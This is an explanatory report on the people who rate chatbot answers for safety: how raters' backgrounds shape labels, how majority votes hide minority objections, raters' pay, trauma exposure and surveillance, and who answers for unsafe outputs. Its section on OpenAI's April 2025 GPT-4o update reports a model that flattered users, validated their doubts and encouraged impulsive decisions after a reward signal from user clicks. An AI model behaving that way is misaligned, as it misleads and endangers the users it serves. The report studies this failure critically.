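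Age had the clearest effect of its own. Younger raters said "unsafe" more often. By the same calculation, a White man in Generation Z would say it about 16% of the time, and one in Generation X or older about 6%. (One sentence in the paper's results states the reverse, but the paper's coefficients, chart and discussion all support the direction given here.) The pattern reversed in the lynching example, where 67% of the oldest group said "unsafe", compared with 55% of Generation Z.

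The most striking results come from very few raters. South Asian raters' chance of saying "unsafe" appeared to rise from 11% in the first round to 63% in DICES-350, but that set used only US raters, and the published paper lists just five South Asians in the US. Indigenous raters without a college education seemed about three times as likely as White raters to say "unsafe", but there were only ten Indigenous raters in all, and the interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71 times. Adding interactions between race and other traits barely improved the model, which explained 60.4% of the variation with or without them.

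### Images and more recent studies

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) addresses similar questions about images that AI systems generated from written prompts. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller analysis. The researchers recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and had 20 to 30 of the groups rate each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs.

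The average differences were small. If a woman and a man rated the same pair, the woman had a 0.55 probability of giving the higher harm score, where 0.50 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White one, and 0.503 for a Generation Z rater compared with a Generation X one. With so many ratings, even the last difference was statistically significant, though it has no practical importance.

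Differences between groups were again clearer for combinations of traits than for single traits. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Generation Z as a whole scored 1.04 and Black raters 1.12, but Black raters in Generation Z scored 1.39.

Changing the wording of the question shifted both men's and women's harm ratings by more than the original gap between them. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, on a scale from 0 to 4, men gave an average of 0.85 and women 1.08. When asked how harmful other people would find it, men averaged 1.24 and women 1.33, which cut the gap by more than half. A developer who writes "you" instead of "others" in the guidelines will get lower harm ratings from the same people.

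*Just a strange pic* (2025), which also examines ratings of AI images, looked into why women gave higher scores. The gap barely changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, so women were not simply reacting to pictures of women.

Group differences were larger for some kinds of image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and found that South Asian, Latino or Black panels would probably flag 24 to 28 of the 450 bias-related pairs that a panel of everyone else would pass. Trained policy raters missed many bias cases too. The experts rated about 25% of all pairs safe when the diverse raters rated them unsafe, the reverse of the pattern in DICES. The usual gap is probably smaller, because the researchers favoured pairs on which the experts disagreed and used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores.

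Several studies from 2026 found little or no demographic effect. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in everyday dilemmas, and all recorded groups made similar choices. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), 109 US participants rated possible harms from AI, and their ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Only about 13 participants were Black, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

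In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts, chosen with an emphasis on borderline cases, for harm from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores, and race on its own was not a significant predictor.

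These results are compatible if groups differ sharply on a few subjects and hardly at all on the rest. The average effect would then be small, as most of these studies found, even though raters of different races could disagree about a reply on lynching. A rater's ethnicity would also be a poor predictor of how that person will judge the next conversation.

### How a majority vote hides a minority

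Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's answers to messages like the night vet's. In ten of the conversations, the chatbot advises a pregnant employee to apologise for the inconvenience. Seven raters find the advice polite and mark it safe. The other three, who have lost shifts while pregnant, mark it harmful every time. The final dataset keeps only the majority label, so it lists all ten answers as safe and omits the objections.

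Here, the same three people cast the three "unsafe" votes each time, and they always agree with one another. If the votes came from different people each time, they might be mistakes. A majority vote treats both cases alike because it discards who cast each vote.

Hiring more raters does not help if the mix stays the same. A panel of three drawn at random from these ten people would reach an "unsafe" majority about 18% of the time, when it happened to include two or three of the objectors. With a panel of five, this falls to 8%, and with all ten it never happens. Larger panels make the label more consistent, but in this case they also make the minority more likely to be outvoted.

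Preference comparisons have a similar problem. If 70% of raters prefer an apologetic email and 30% a firm one, training pushes the chatbot towards apologetic emails for everyone, including users who would prefer a firm one.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for this effect in DICES. Most demographic groups objected to some replies that the overall majority called safe, and the simple models could often identify what those replies had in common. Training a model only on the majority's labels would leave these objections out.

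### Alternatives to the majority vote

More raters per conversation still help, because the result depends less on who happens to be on the panel. Homan and colleagues suggest that a developer short of money should have each person rate fewer conversations, so that more people can rate each one. Each rater would also see a smaller amount of harmful material and get less tired.

Developers can report results by group, which would have shown the split over the lynching reply. This requires enough raters in each group, and the total needed grows quickly. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities make 30 groups, so even one rating from each means 30 ratings per item. Raters must also disclose personal details to their employer. Homan and colleagues merged some small categories because reporting them separately could have identified individuals.

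Another option is to keep the whole distribution of votes. The vet's ten raters would then produce a label of "30% unsafe", and a model could learn to predict that share. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) discusses earlier research that recovered minority views by predicting each rater's answer separately. Li and colleagues also found that safety models predicted people's judgements better when tailored to the individual.

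Someone still has to decide what the chatbot should do with an answer that 30% of people find harmful. If the developer blocks any answer that at least three of ten raters flag, and each rater wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, about 7% of harmless answers will be blocked by chance. Checking whether the same people keep objecting would help separate these errors from a real minority view.

Expert adjudication works best when a question has a correct answer that most raters would not know. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested it on a harder problem in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, where three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences in scores come from the responses and close to 0 when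 they come from the raters or from chance. Across the eight qualities the psychiatrists scored, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a reliable answer. Interviews showed that one put immediate safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores might describe a response that none of them would recommend. With only three experts, the study cannot show how common such disagreements are among psychiatrists, but it shows that hiring specialists may not produce a single answer.

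Developers can also ask the public to help write the guidelines. This gives people a say before thousands of labels depend on the rules. It would suit questions such as whether a chatbot may change the subject. But a public vote on a rule can override a minority just as a panel can, and broad principles leave much undecided. Oesterling and colleagues cite a rule that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Almost anyone could support that rule, but raters would still have to guess how it applies to the vet's email.

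### Whose judgement a safety label should record

These methods serve different aims, and researchers disagree about which aim is right. One view is that a label should record whether an answer breaks a written policy. The raters for *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test covering 13 language settings, saw the relevant rule beside each text and decided whether the text broke it. Their individual judgements matched the test's model-generated labels 81.6% of the time overall, and 72.6% of the time for chatbot responses, which the designers had deliberately made borderline.

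With a fixed policy, anyone who can read the rule can check the label, and a rater's personal views should matter less. But raters can apply a bad rule consistently, and even perfect agreement among them will not reveal a harm that the policy leaves out.

Another view is that labels should reflect the public, since the public uses the chatbot. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from a broad range of backgrounds. But a panel that mirrors the population will contain few members of any small group, and a majority vote can override their judgement.

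Some researchers would therefore give more weight to the people an answer could hurt. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the raters. Homan and colleagues point out that coded racist language can look harmless to anyone who has not learned to recognise it. But 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe, so no single member can speak for the group. This approach could also mean that the people who already face the most abuse have to read more of it at work. Rastogi and colleagues add that a group's sensitivity on a rating task does not by itself establish who is best suited to judge.

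In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test covering several languages and cultures, raters follow written standards but decide whether an answer is harmful in the legal and social context of a particular place. They record severity separately and must give a written explanation for any answer they cannot assess. This approach allows for differences between places, though people in the same place can still disagree.

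The best choice of raters depends on what the label is for. A lawyer should judge whether the vet's email gets the law on pregnancy discrimination wrong, and a vote would add nothing. When the question is whether the email is demeaning, people who have been in the vet's position deserve more weight than three votes out of ten. If a developer combines both judgements in one "safe" label, nobody else can tell which question the raters answered.

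## Pay, pressure and surveillance in rating work

The person who rates the night vet's email may be an employee, an agency worker or a freelancer who is paid only once the task is accepted. These terms affect how long a rater can afford to spend on the email, and whether they can afford to turn down the next task if it describes a suicide.

### Employees, agency staff and freelancers

A vendor's own employees have a wage and the basic legal protections of a job. Agency staff may do the same work with fewer benefits. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic's subcontractors often hire people as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as contractors, who get no paid time off even when they are ill. Platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier use freelancers, who as independent contractors have no right under US law to a minimum wage, overtime or compensation for injuries at work.

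Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year with no weeks off. Median hourly pay was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21.00 for full-time employees and $20.50 for contractors. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22% had at some point been homeless because they could not afford housing.

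The organisers tested the questions on union members, then spread the survey through social media and workers' networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and the union has an interest in the result. Some respondents were writers or content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. The results are therefore good evidence that such conditions exist, but they don't reliably describe the average US rater.

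Pay varies widely between countries and kinds of work. For *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a 2025 investigation for the news agency AFP, Rojas interviewed workers in several countries and put their complaints to the companies. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes one freelancer's earnings. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) assesses a single vendor, Humans in the Loop, for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

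| Work and place | Pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish, Outlier | $30–50 an hour, advertised | Rojas, 2025 |
| Search rater on Google products, Missouri | $14 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 |
| Labellers for Humans in the Loop, mainly in Syria and Bulgaria | At least €4 an hour, then €5 from March 2025 | Alyanak and colleagues, 2025 |
| Freelancer comparing chatbot answers on Outlier, India | $20–30 for about 15 hours, which never arrived | AlgorithmWatch, 2025 |
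| Freelancer on five platforms, Colombia | 5–25 US cents a task | Rojas, 2025 |
| Labellers on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform | About one US cent for tasks that can take hours | Rojas, 2025 |

Scale told Rojas that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. A cent for several hours' work would be below any minimum wage, so the two accounts can't both be right about the same tasks. Rojas cites no pay records that would show which is correct. Even if Scale pays at least the local minimum wage, it can pay much less in Kenya than in California. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour.

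The expert rates are attractive but apply only while there is expert work to do. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited biology specialists, gave them a single task that used their training, and then put them on the same work as everyone else. Many respondents still wanted to keep their jobs. About a third had a disability, and people who were ill or looking after children valued work they could do at home on their own schedule.

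### Unpaid hours and suspended accounts

An hourly rate covers only the hours that the vendor counts. Two-thirds of the respondents in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. At the median, a worker earns $435 for 29 paid hours, or $15.00 an hour. Three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the real rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. AlgorithmWatch quotes a higher estimate, that about 34% of the time spent working on a platform is unpaid, which would reduce $15 an hour to about $9.90.

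Workers spend some of their unpaid time trying to get work. Just over half of respondents received no pay for taking qualification tests, and passing a test does not guarantee any tasks. Among contractors, 56% also trained without pay.

Work can also stop without warning. Of the 31% of respondents who had been suspended, 88% lost their pay during the suspension. Vendors often use software to flag people who miss a target or seem to break a rule. One former Outlier worker received what looked like a template email and was locked out for three months, until a manager who knew them intervened. The freelancer in India lost the whole $20–30 when Outlier suspended the account for a breach of policy. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

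Disputes like these are hard to check from outside, partly because vendors ask raters to sign confidentiality agreements. Oskarina Fuentes, the freelancer in Colombia, told Rojas that a platform owed her about $900 for three months' work, but an agreement stopped her from naming the platform. These agreements also make it harder for raters to describe the job to a new employer, and may deter them from reporting a dangerous answer even where the law would protect them.

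Raters have organised, with mixed results. Google's search raters won their first pay rise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. In September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who worked on Google's Gemini, after several had complained about pay and conditions. Workers have accused the company of retaliation, though the timing alone cannot prove it. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Rojas, and Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for their working conditions.

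In late 2025, Kenya's 800-member Data Labelers Association was preparing a code of conduct that called for fair pay, breaks and psychological support. It was also considering legal action against Remotasks, which labellers accuse of cutting off their accounts in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Remotasks's owner, Scale, said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed work. Scale also faced several US lawsuits over unpaid wages, the classification of workers as contractors, and exposure to traumatic material. It declined to discuss the lawsuits.

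### How pay shrinks on its way to the worker

Even when a developer's contract with a vendor sets a minimum wage, raters may not receive the full amount. The clearest evidence comes from Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives work to refugees and people in conflict zones, partly through local charities and small firms.

Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with up to two points for each. It awards a point only when it finds clear evidence that the company meets the standard. Between June 2024 and May 2025, Alyanak and colleagues studied the vendor's documents, questioned its managers and managers at partner organisations, collected 19 survey replies and interviewed six workers. The vendor had about 125 active workers in an average quarter.

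The vendor's minimum was €4 an hour, but one worker who expected about €4.23 received about €3 after bank and transfer fees. In late 2024, the company began asking workers what they had actually received and found that some could be losing up to 40% of their expected earnings to fees, currency conversion and tax, which would reduce €4 to €2.40. The company then raised the minimum to €5 and barred its partners from taking more than 10% for fees, which should leave at least €4.50 before tax. It also agreed to ask at least a tenth of its workers every quarter what they had received, or about 13 people in a workforce of 125.

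Fairwork gave Humans in the Loop six out of ten. The company earned both points for pay but missed one for conditions because its freelancers have no paid time off. The score counts 14 changes the company made during the assessment, so it reflects the new rules more than the conditions most workers had known. The company also volunteered for the assessment and helped circulate the invitation to workers. Fairwork could not recruit workers from every partner, some of which operate in war zones.

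The vendor mostly labels data for uses such as medicine, farming and cars, so the study provides little evidence about how it feels to rate a chatbot. Its lesson about pay applies more widely, because rating work passes through similar outsourcing chains. Of 116 outsourcing companies that Alyanak and colleagues identified, 94% did at least some of their work in the Global South and 80% did all of it there. A vendor's invoice doesn't show whether raters earn the agreed minimum, so a developer that wants to know has to ask them.

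### Violent, sexual and suicidal material

Safety raters have to read or watch the kind of harmful material that chatbots are supposed to refuse to produce. Plaintiffs in the cases against Scale said they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as how to kill oneself or poison someone. One worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about videos of people dying and cats being tortured. Others described exhaustion, illness and the loss of close relationships.

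These accounts are credible, but testimony and legal claims cannot show how many raters become ill or how much of the illness the material causes. To measure this, researchers would give raters standard questionnaires for anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, ideally before their first disturbing task and again some months later. They would also need a comparison group of raters doing harmless tasks with similar pay and hours. Otherwise they could easily confuse the effect of the material with that of earlier trauma or the strain of insecure work. One worker in the US study already had complex post-traumatic stress disorder. Another, Krista Pawloski, was drained by the fear of missing well-paid tasks, which led her to leave her computer on overnight and start work at 3 am.

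In the survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Another 22% could get therapy by phone or video, 11% had paid "wellness time", and only 1% had a limit on how long they spent on sensitive content. The survey did not test whether any of these measures worked, so the arguments for each depend mostly on how it changes a rater's exposure to sensitive content.

Rotating workers to other tasks limits how much of the material any one person sees. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the vendor Accenture, suggested moving workers to other work at the same pay after six months to a year at most. But rotation also means that more people see the material, and those who have learned to judge it keep leaving.

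Blurring can make an image less vivid while the rater decides whether to look more closely. It would have been little help to the Kenyan labellers in Rojas's report, who had to zoom in on wounds and trace their outlines. It helps even less with text, because a rater can't judge a reply to a suicidal message without reading the message.

Counselling comes after the exposure and depends on what the employer provides. Scale told Rojas that it offers mental health resources and an anonymous support line. A worker in the US study received emails from an animated character about wellness habits, which did not help.

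Raters can avoid sensitive content by refusing to view it, but some risk losing work or pay if they do. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for such content. Most workers said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. The Telus worker who had watched the videos feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks at all. Scale says its workers get a warning and can stop at any time, though someone paid only for finished tasks may lose money by stopping.

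Refusal could also change the safety ratings. If the raters most disturbed by a subject opt out, those who remain may judge it more leniently, and reported harm would fall even if the model had not changed. A developer could check for this by comparing the early ratings of people who later opted out with the early ratings of those who stayed.

### Tracking, face scans and screenshots

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, over alleged tracking of workers on its Outlier platform (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Each complaint is on behalf of one worker. Two went to Austria's regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. No single regulator takes the lead because Scale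 has no main office in the EU (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers by noyb's count, but the complaints do not establish how many of them it tracked.

The first allegation is that Outlier lets advertising and analytics companies track people while they work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that in the Dutch case, a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and the analytics company Fullstory, among others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies platform work and helped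 with the complaints, found that the data could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, questioned why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks workers are doing.

The complaints also object to identity checks by Persona, a company that collects identity documents and video of workers' faces. They call the checks invasive and allege that Outlier repeated them without explanation. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none received an answer. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to reply.

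No regulator had ruled on these allegations by early November 2026. Scale called them "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and obtains consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly.

Some of these aims also serve users. If a vendor never checks who is using an account, it cannot tell whether the person reading the vet's message is the one who signed the confidentiality agreement. That could justify an identity check and perhaps some monitoring, but it's hard to see why it would require a connection to LinkedIn.

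Scale has a separate screen-monitoring tool, which workers switch on themselves for some projects. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, examined the company's notice of 19 August 2026. The tool can take a screenshot about once a minute, capturing other tabs and information about third parties. Scale ordinarily deletes the screenshots after seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. Software can trigger a suspension or withhold payment, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

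Workers may refuse the tool, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale's public reply stresses consent, but the notice relies on "legitimate interests" for this tool. That is a different legal basis, which requires the company to weigh its needs against workers' rights. Popular AI suggests this complicates the company's defence. Legitimate interests may also be the more honest basis, since a worker who needs the money isn't entirely free to refuse.

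Screen monitoring could expose users too. If the vet's message is open when the tool takes a screenshot, Scale gets another copy of it as an image, which a filter built for text may not recognise. Deleting the original conversation might not remove that copy.

Monitoring may put pressure on workers. Equitable Growth (2024), a US research organisation, found that workers under more intensive electronic monitoring reported more anxiety, injuries and pressure to work at an unhealthy speed. The research covers US workers in general rather than raters, and the link may exist because employers monitor more closely in jobs that were already stressful.

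### How working conditions affect ratings

A time limit can affect a rating directly. In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, a rater earns about $1.17 for a five-minute task, and taking ten minutes to be sure halves the hourly rate to $7.

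Some Outlier projects had a harsher rule. If a rater went over the maximum time, often an hour or two, the task expired and paid nothing. A rater who was still unsure 59 minutes into a task with a one-hour limit could submit a guess for full pay, but would earn nothing if they took a few more minutes to decide.

Bonuses can also reward speed. Thomas Le Bonniec, a DiPLab researcher, interviewed workers and told Reuters that, by their account, Outlier had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Bot Mutiny repeats the figures. That pace allows just over seven minutes per task without sleep, or less than five with eight hours of sleep. If a careful check took ten minutes, 200 of them would take more than 33 hours.

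Raters can avoid rushing by skipping a task or passing it on. More than 60% of respondents did so at least occasionally because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week. This is better than guessing, but long conversations could end up with fewer ratings than short ones, or be rated by the people least concerned about accuracy.

Poor preparation may also cause errors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they lacked training for, though that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". 46% said this happened several times a week or more. Only 14% found the standards for staying in the job completely clear. In late 2024, Google also stopped encouraging its Gemini raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked, and told them to rate the parts they understood. Under that policy, a rater with no legal training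 might approve the vet's email for its tone and grammar, and the developer could mistake this for approval of the email's legal advice.

Andrew Lauzon, a rater whom GlobalLogic dismissed in 2025, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something, because independent research took too long. A rater who does this may approve a false answer because Gemini makes the same mistake twice. Extra raters would not help catch the mistake if they all consulted the same model.

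This evidence shows directly how raters work, but only indirectly how often they are wrong. AWU-CWA and TechEquity collected workers' accounts and did not compare the workers' ratings with correct answers. One fact-checker in the study guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work, but gave no count. Wen and colleagues' experiment did not vary the time allowed, so it does not show whether tight limits cause errors. It is reasonable to infer that they do, but the size of the effect is unknown and probably depends on the task. Five minutes may be plenty for choosing between two short emails but far too little for judging a long medical answer.

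Better conditions would not remove every problem, as the disagreements among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists show. Higher pay could keep experienced raters in the job, but doubling the fee for each task also doubles what a rater gains by hurrying. An hourly wage without a strict time limit removes that incentive but costs the vendor more when raters are slow.

A vendor could measure the effect of time limits by hiding answers with known errors among the ordinary tasks, randomly assigning raters a limit of five or ten minutes, and counting how many errors each group caught. If the longer limit raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%, about 350 hidden errors per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if each rater saw many of them. Telus already scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks, so it has much of what it would need to run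 the experiment. But the shorter limit keeps the vendor's costs down, so a developer that wanted the answer might have to pay for the experiment and the extra minutes.

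## Who is responsible for what raters find

A rater who has time to spot a dangerous answer can usually only mark it. Someone else has to see the mark, understand it and have the authority to act. So when a chatbot harms somebody, it helps to ask who labelled the answer, who knew about the problem, and who could have changed the model or withheld it from users. These are often different people and may work for different companies.

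### Labelling, knowing and deciding

Suppose 20 raters each see a chatbot give one wrong answer about medicines in pregnancy. Each labels the answer as a failure without knowing about the other 19. An analyst at the developer would have found the pattern if asked to sort the labels by subject, but an analyst can't withdraw a model. An executive can, but may see only an overall safety score. A developer can therefore hold all the evidence of a fault while none of its staff know the fault exists. Their ignorance is a poor excuse for the developer, since it decided who would look at the labels and how.

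Raters rarely do more than label, partly because many work for vendors and are separated by at least one layer of contracting from the people who could fix the model. They also leave their jobs quickly. The median respondent to the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had been with their employer for a year, so a rater may have left before anyone asks why an answer passed.

People who review flagged conversations have more influence and responsibility than a rater choosing between two emails, because dismissing a case may end it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs closer investigation or poses little risk. But reviewers still apply criteria that someone else wrote.

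### Blaming the nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for failures, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when the plane's speed readings failed, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although reliance on automation had helped leave them unprepared.

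A developer could treat a rater in the same way. If the vet's email gets the law wrong, the company can point out that a human approved it. But the rater may have had five minutes to review it, no legal training, and guidelines that didn't cover employment law. Dismissing the rater doesn't change those conditions, so the next one will probably make the same mistake.

The comparison has limits. Elish's pilots were at the controls when things went wrong, and investigators examined everything they did. Raters work out of sight, often months before the harm, so the public is more likely to blame the company, and the rater's punishment is more likely to be a suspended account. The theory also explains who tends to get blamed, not who deserves it. The contractor who told Cox they picked the worst answers on purpose did something wrong, even if the pay was bad. Executives can also avoid blame without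 shifting it to a rater, by saying that "the process" failed, and then perhaps nobody has to answer for it.

### A record of one unsafe answer

To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator needs to know what each person saw and what they could have done about it. Suppose the night vet asks whether she can keep holding dogs still for X-rays now that she is pregnant. The chatbot replies that this is safe as long as she wears a lead apron. The advice is dangerous, because pregnant staff should leave the holding to someone else or, better, use restraints. Three raters see the answer on 4 March, and the developer keeps this record:

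| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Guideline version | 4.2, which covers medicines in pregnancy but not hazards at work |
| Model version | The release of 24 February |
| Labels | Safe, safe, unsafe |
| Reason given for "unsafe" | Pregnant staff should not hold animals for X-rays |
| Disagreement | Two to one, so the majority label is "safe" |
| Escalation | Rater to vendor's supervisor, 4 March; supervisor to developer's safety team, 9 March |
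| Decision | 11 March: keep the model in service and correct the fault in the update of 2 April |
| Decision-maker | Ruth Palmer, head of model safety |

An investigator who knows the model version can put the same question to the same model. The guideline version matters because the two raters who chose "safe" may have followed their instructions correctly. If so, much of the responsibility for the gap lies with whoever wrote the guidelines. If the developer had kept only the majority label, nobody could later show that a rater had objected.

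Responsibility also depends on the date. Suppose another pregnant vet gets the same advice on 6 March and follows it. The vendor's supervisor already knows about the problem but can't change the model, and the developer has accepted a reporting route that takes five days. If this happens on 20 March instead, Palmer knows about the problem and has the power to act. She may have a good reason to wait, such as the risk that a hasty fix would make other medical answers worse. The record should include that reason, because otherwise she could invent a better one afterwards.

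Keeping such records has drawbacks. People who expect a court to read their words may write less, or have the important conversation by phone. The record also creates another copy of the details about the vet's job and pregnancy, which might remain after the original chat is deleted. Raters can reveal things about themselves when they explain a label, and a vendor could search the entries for raters who object too often and stop giving them work.

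A developer can reduce these risks by giving each rater a code and keeping the list of names elsewhere. It can also replace the vet's message with an invented question that produces the same bad answer. The record should still name the decision-maker, because that person could have stopped the harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People inside OpenAI had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway. The fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review OpenAI published a week after the release.

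The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some of the staff experts who spent time talking to it thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it.

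OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few people were uneasy about it, and chose to launch. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation.

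The raters were the users who clicked thumbs-up, and they couldn't have known that their clicks would help make the chatbot flatter people. The expert testers sensed a problem without identifying it. Whoever approved the launch could have waited and looked into the testers' doubts. OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and accepts that interpreting users' feedback was its own job, so it doesn't shift the blame onto either group. But its review refers to the decision-makers only as "we". It doesn't give the number of testers who objected, or how often testers had had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine. Without those details, it is hard to judge how obvious the mistake was at the time.

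OpenAI promised several changes. It would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

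The rule on blocking launches is probably the most important, because it makes testers' doubts a formal part of the decision. A sycophancy test can detect only sycophancy, and the next fault may be one that no one has thought to measure. OpenAI still decides how much doubt is enough to stop a release.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her younger brother, five students and an educational assistant, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

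O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

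The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. A lawsuit by the husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has tested that claim. OpenAI denies that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved, or that concern for its valuation or image affected the decision.

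Even on OpenAI's account, the software and the reviewers detected the danger signs, and the company could have called the police. The dispute is about the judgement that followed. To assess it fairly, outsiders would need the messages as reviewers saw them in June 2025, the detailed criteria then in force, and the name and reasons of the person who decided. Some of this may come out in court. On 3 December, a US judge refused to keep the chats sealed as a whole, though she allowed redactions of material such as practical guidance on making weapons. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that British Columbia's attorney general had complained in September that OpenAI would not share the chat history with the province.

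The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT, because she had a second account. O'Leary says OpenAI discovered it only after the police had released her name, despite having a system to catch people who return after a ban. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. But closing the first account left the company less able to see what she did next, and the police knew nothing about what she had written there.

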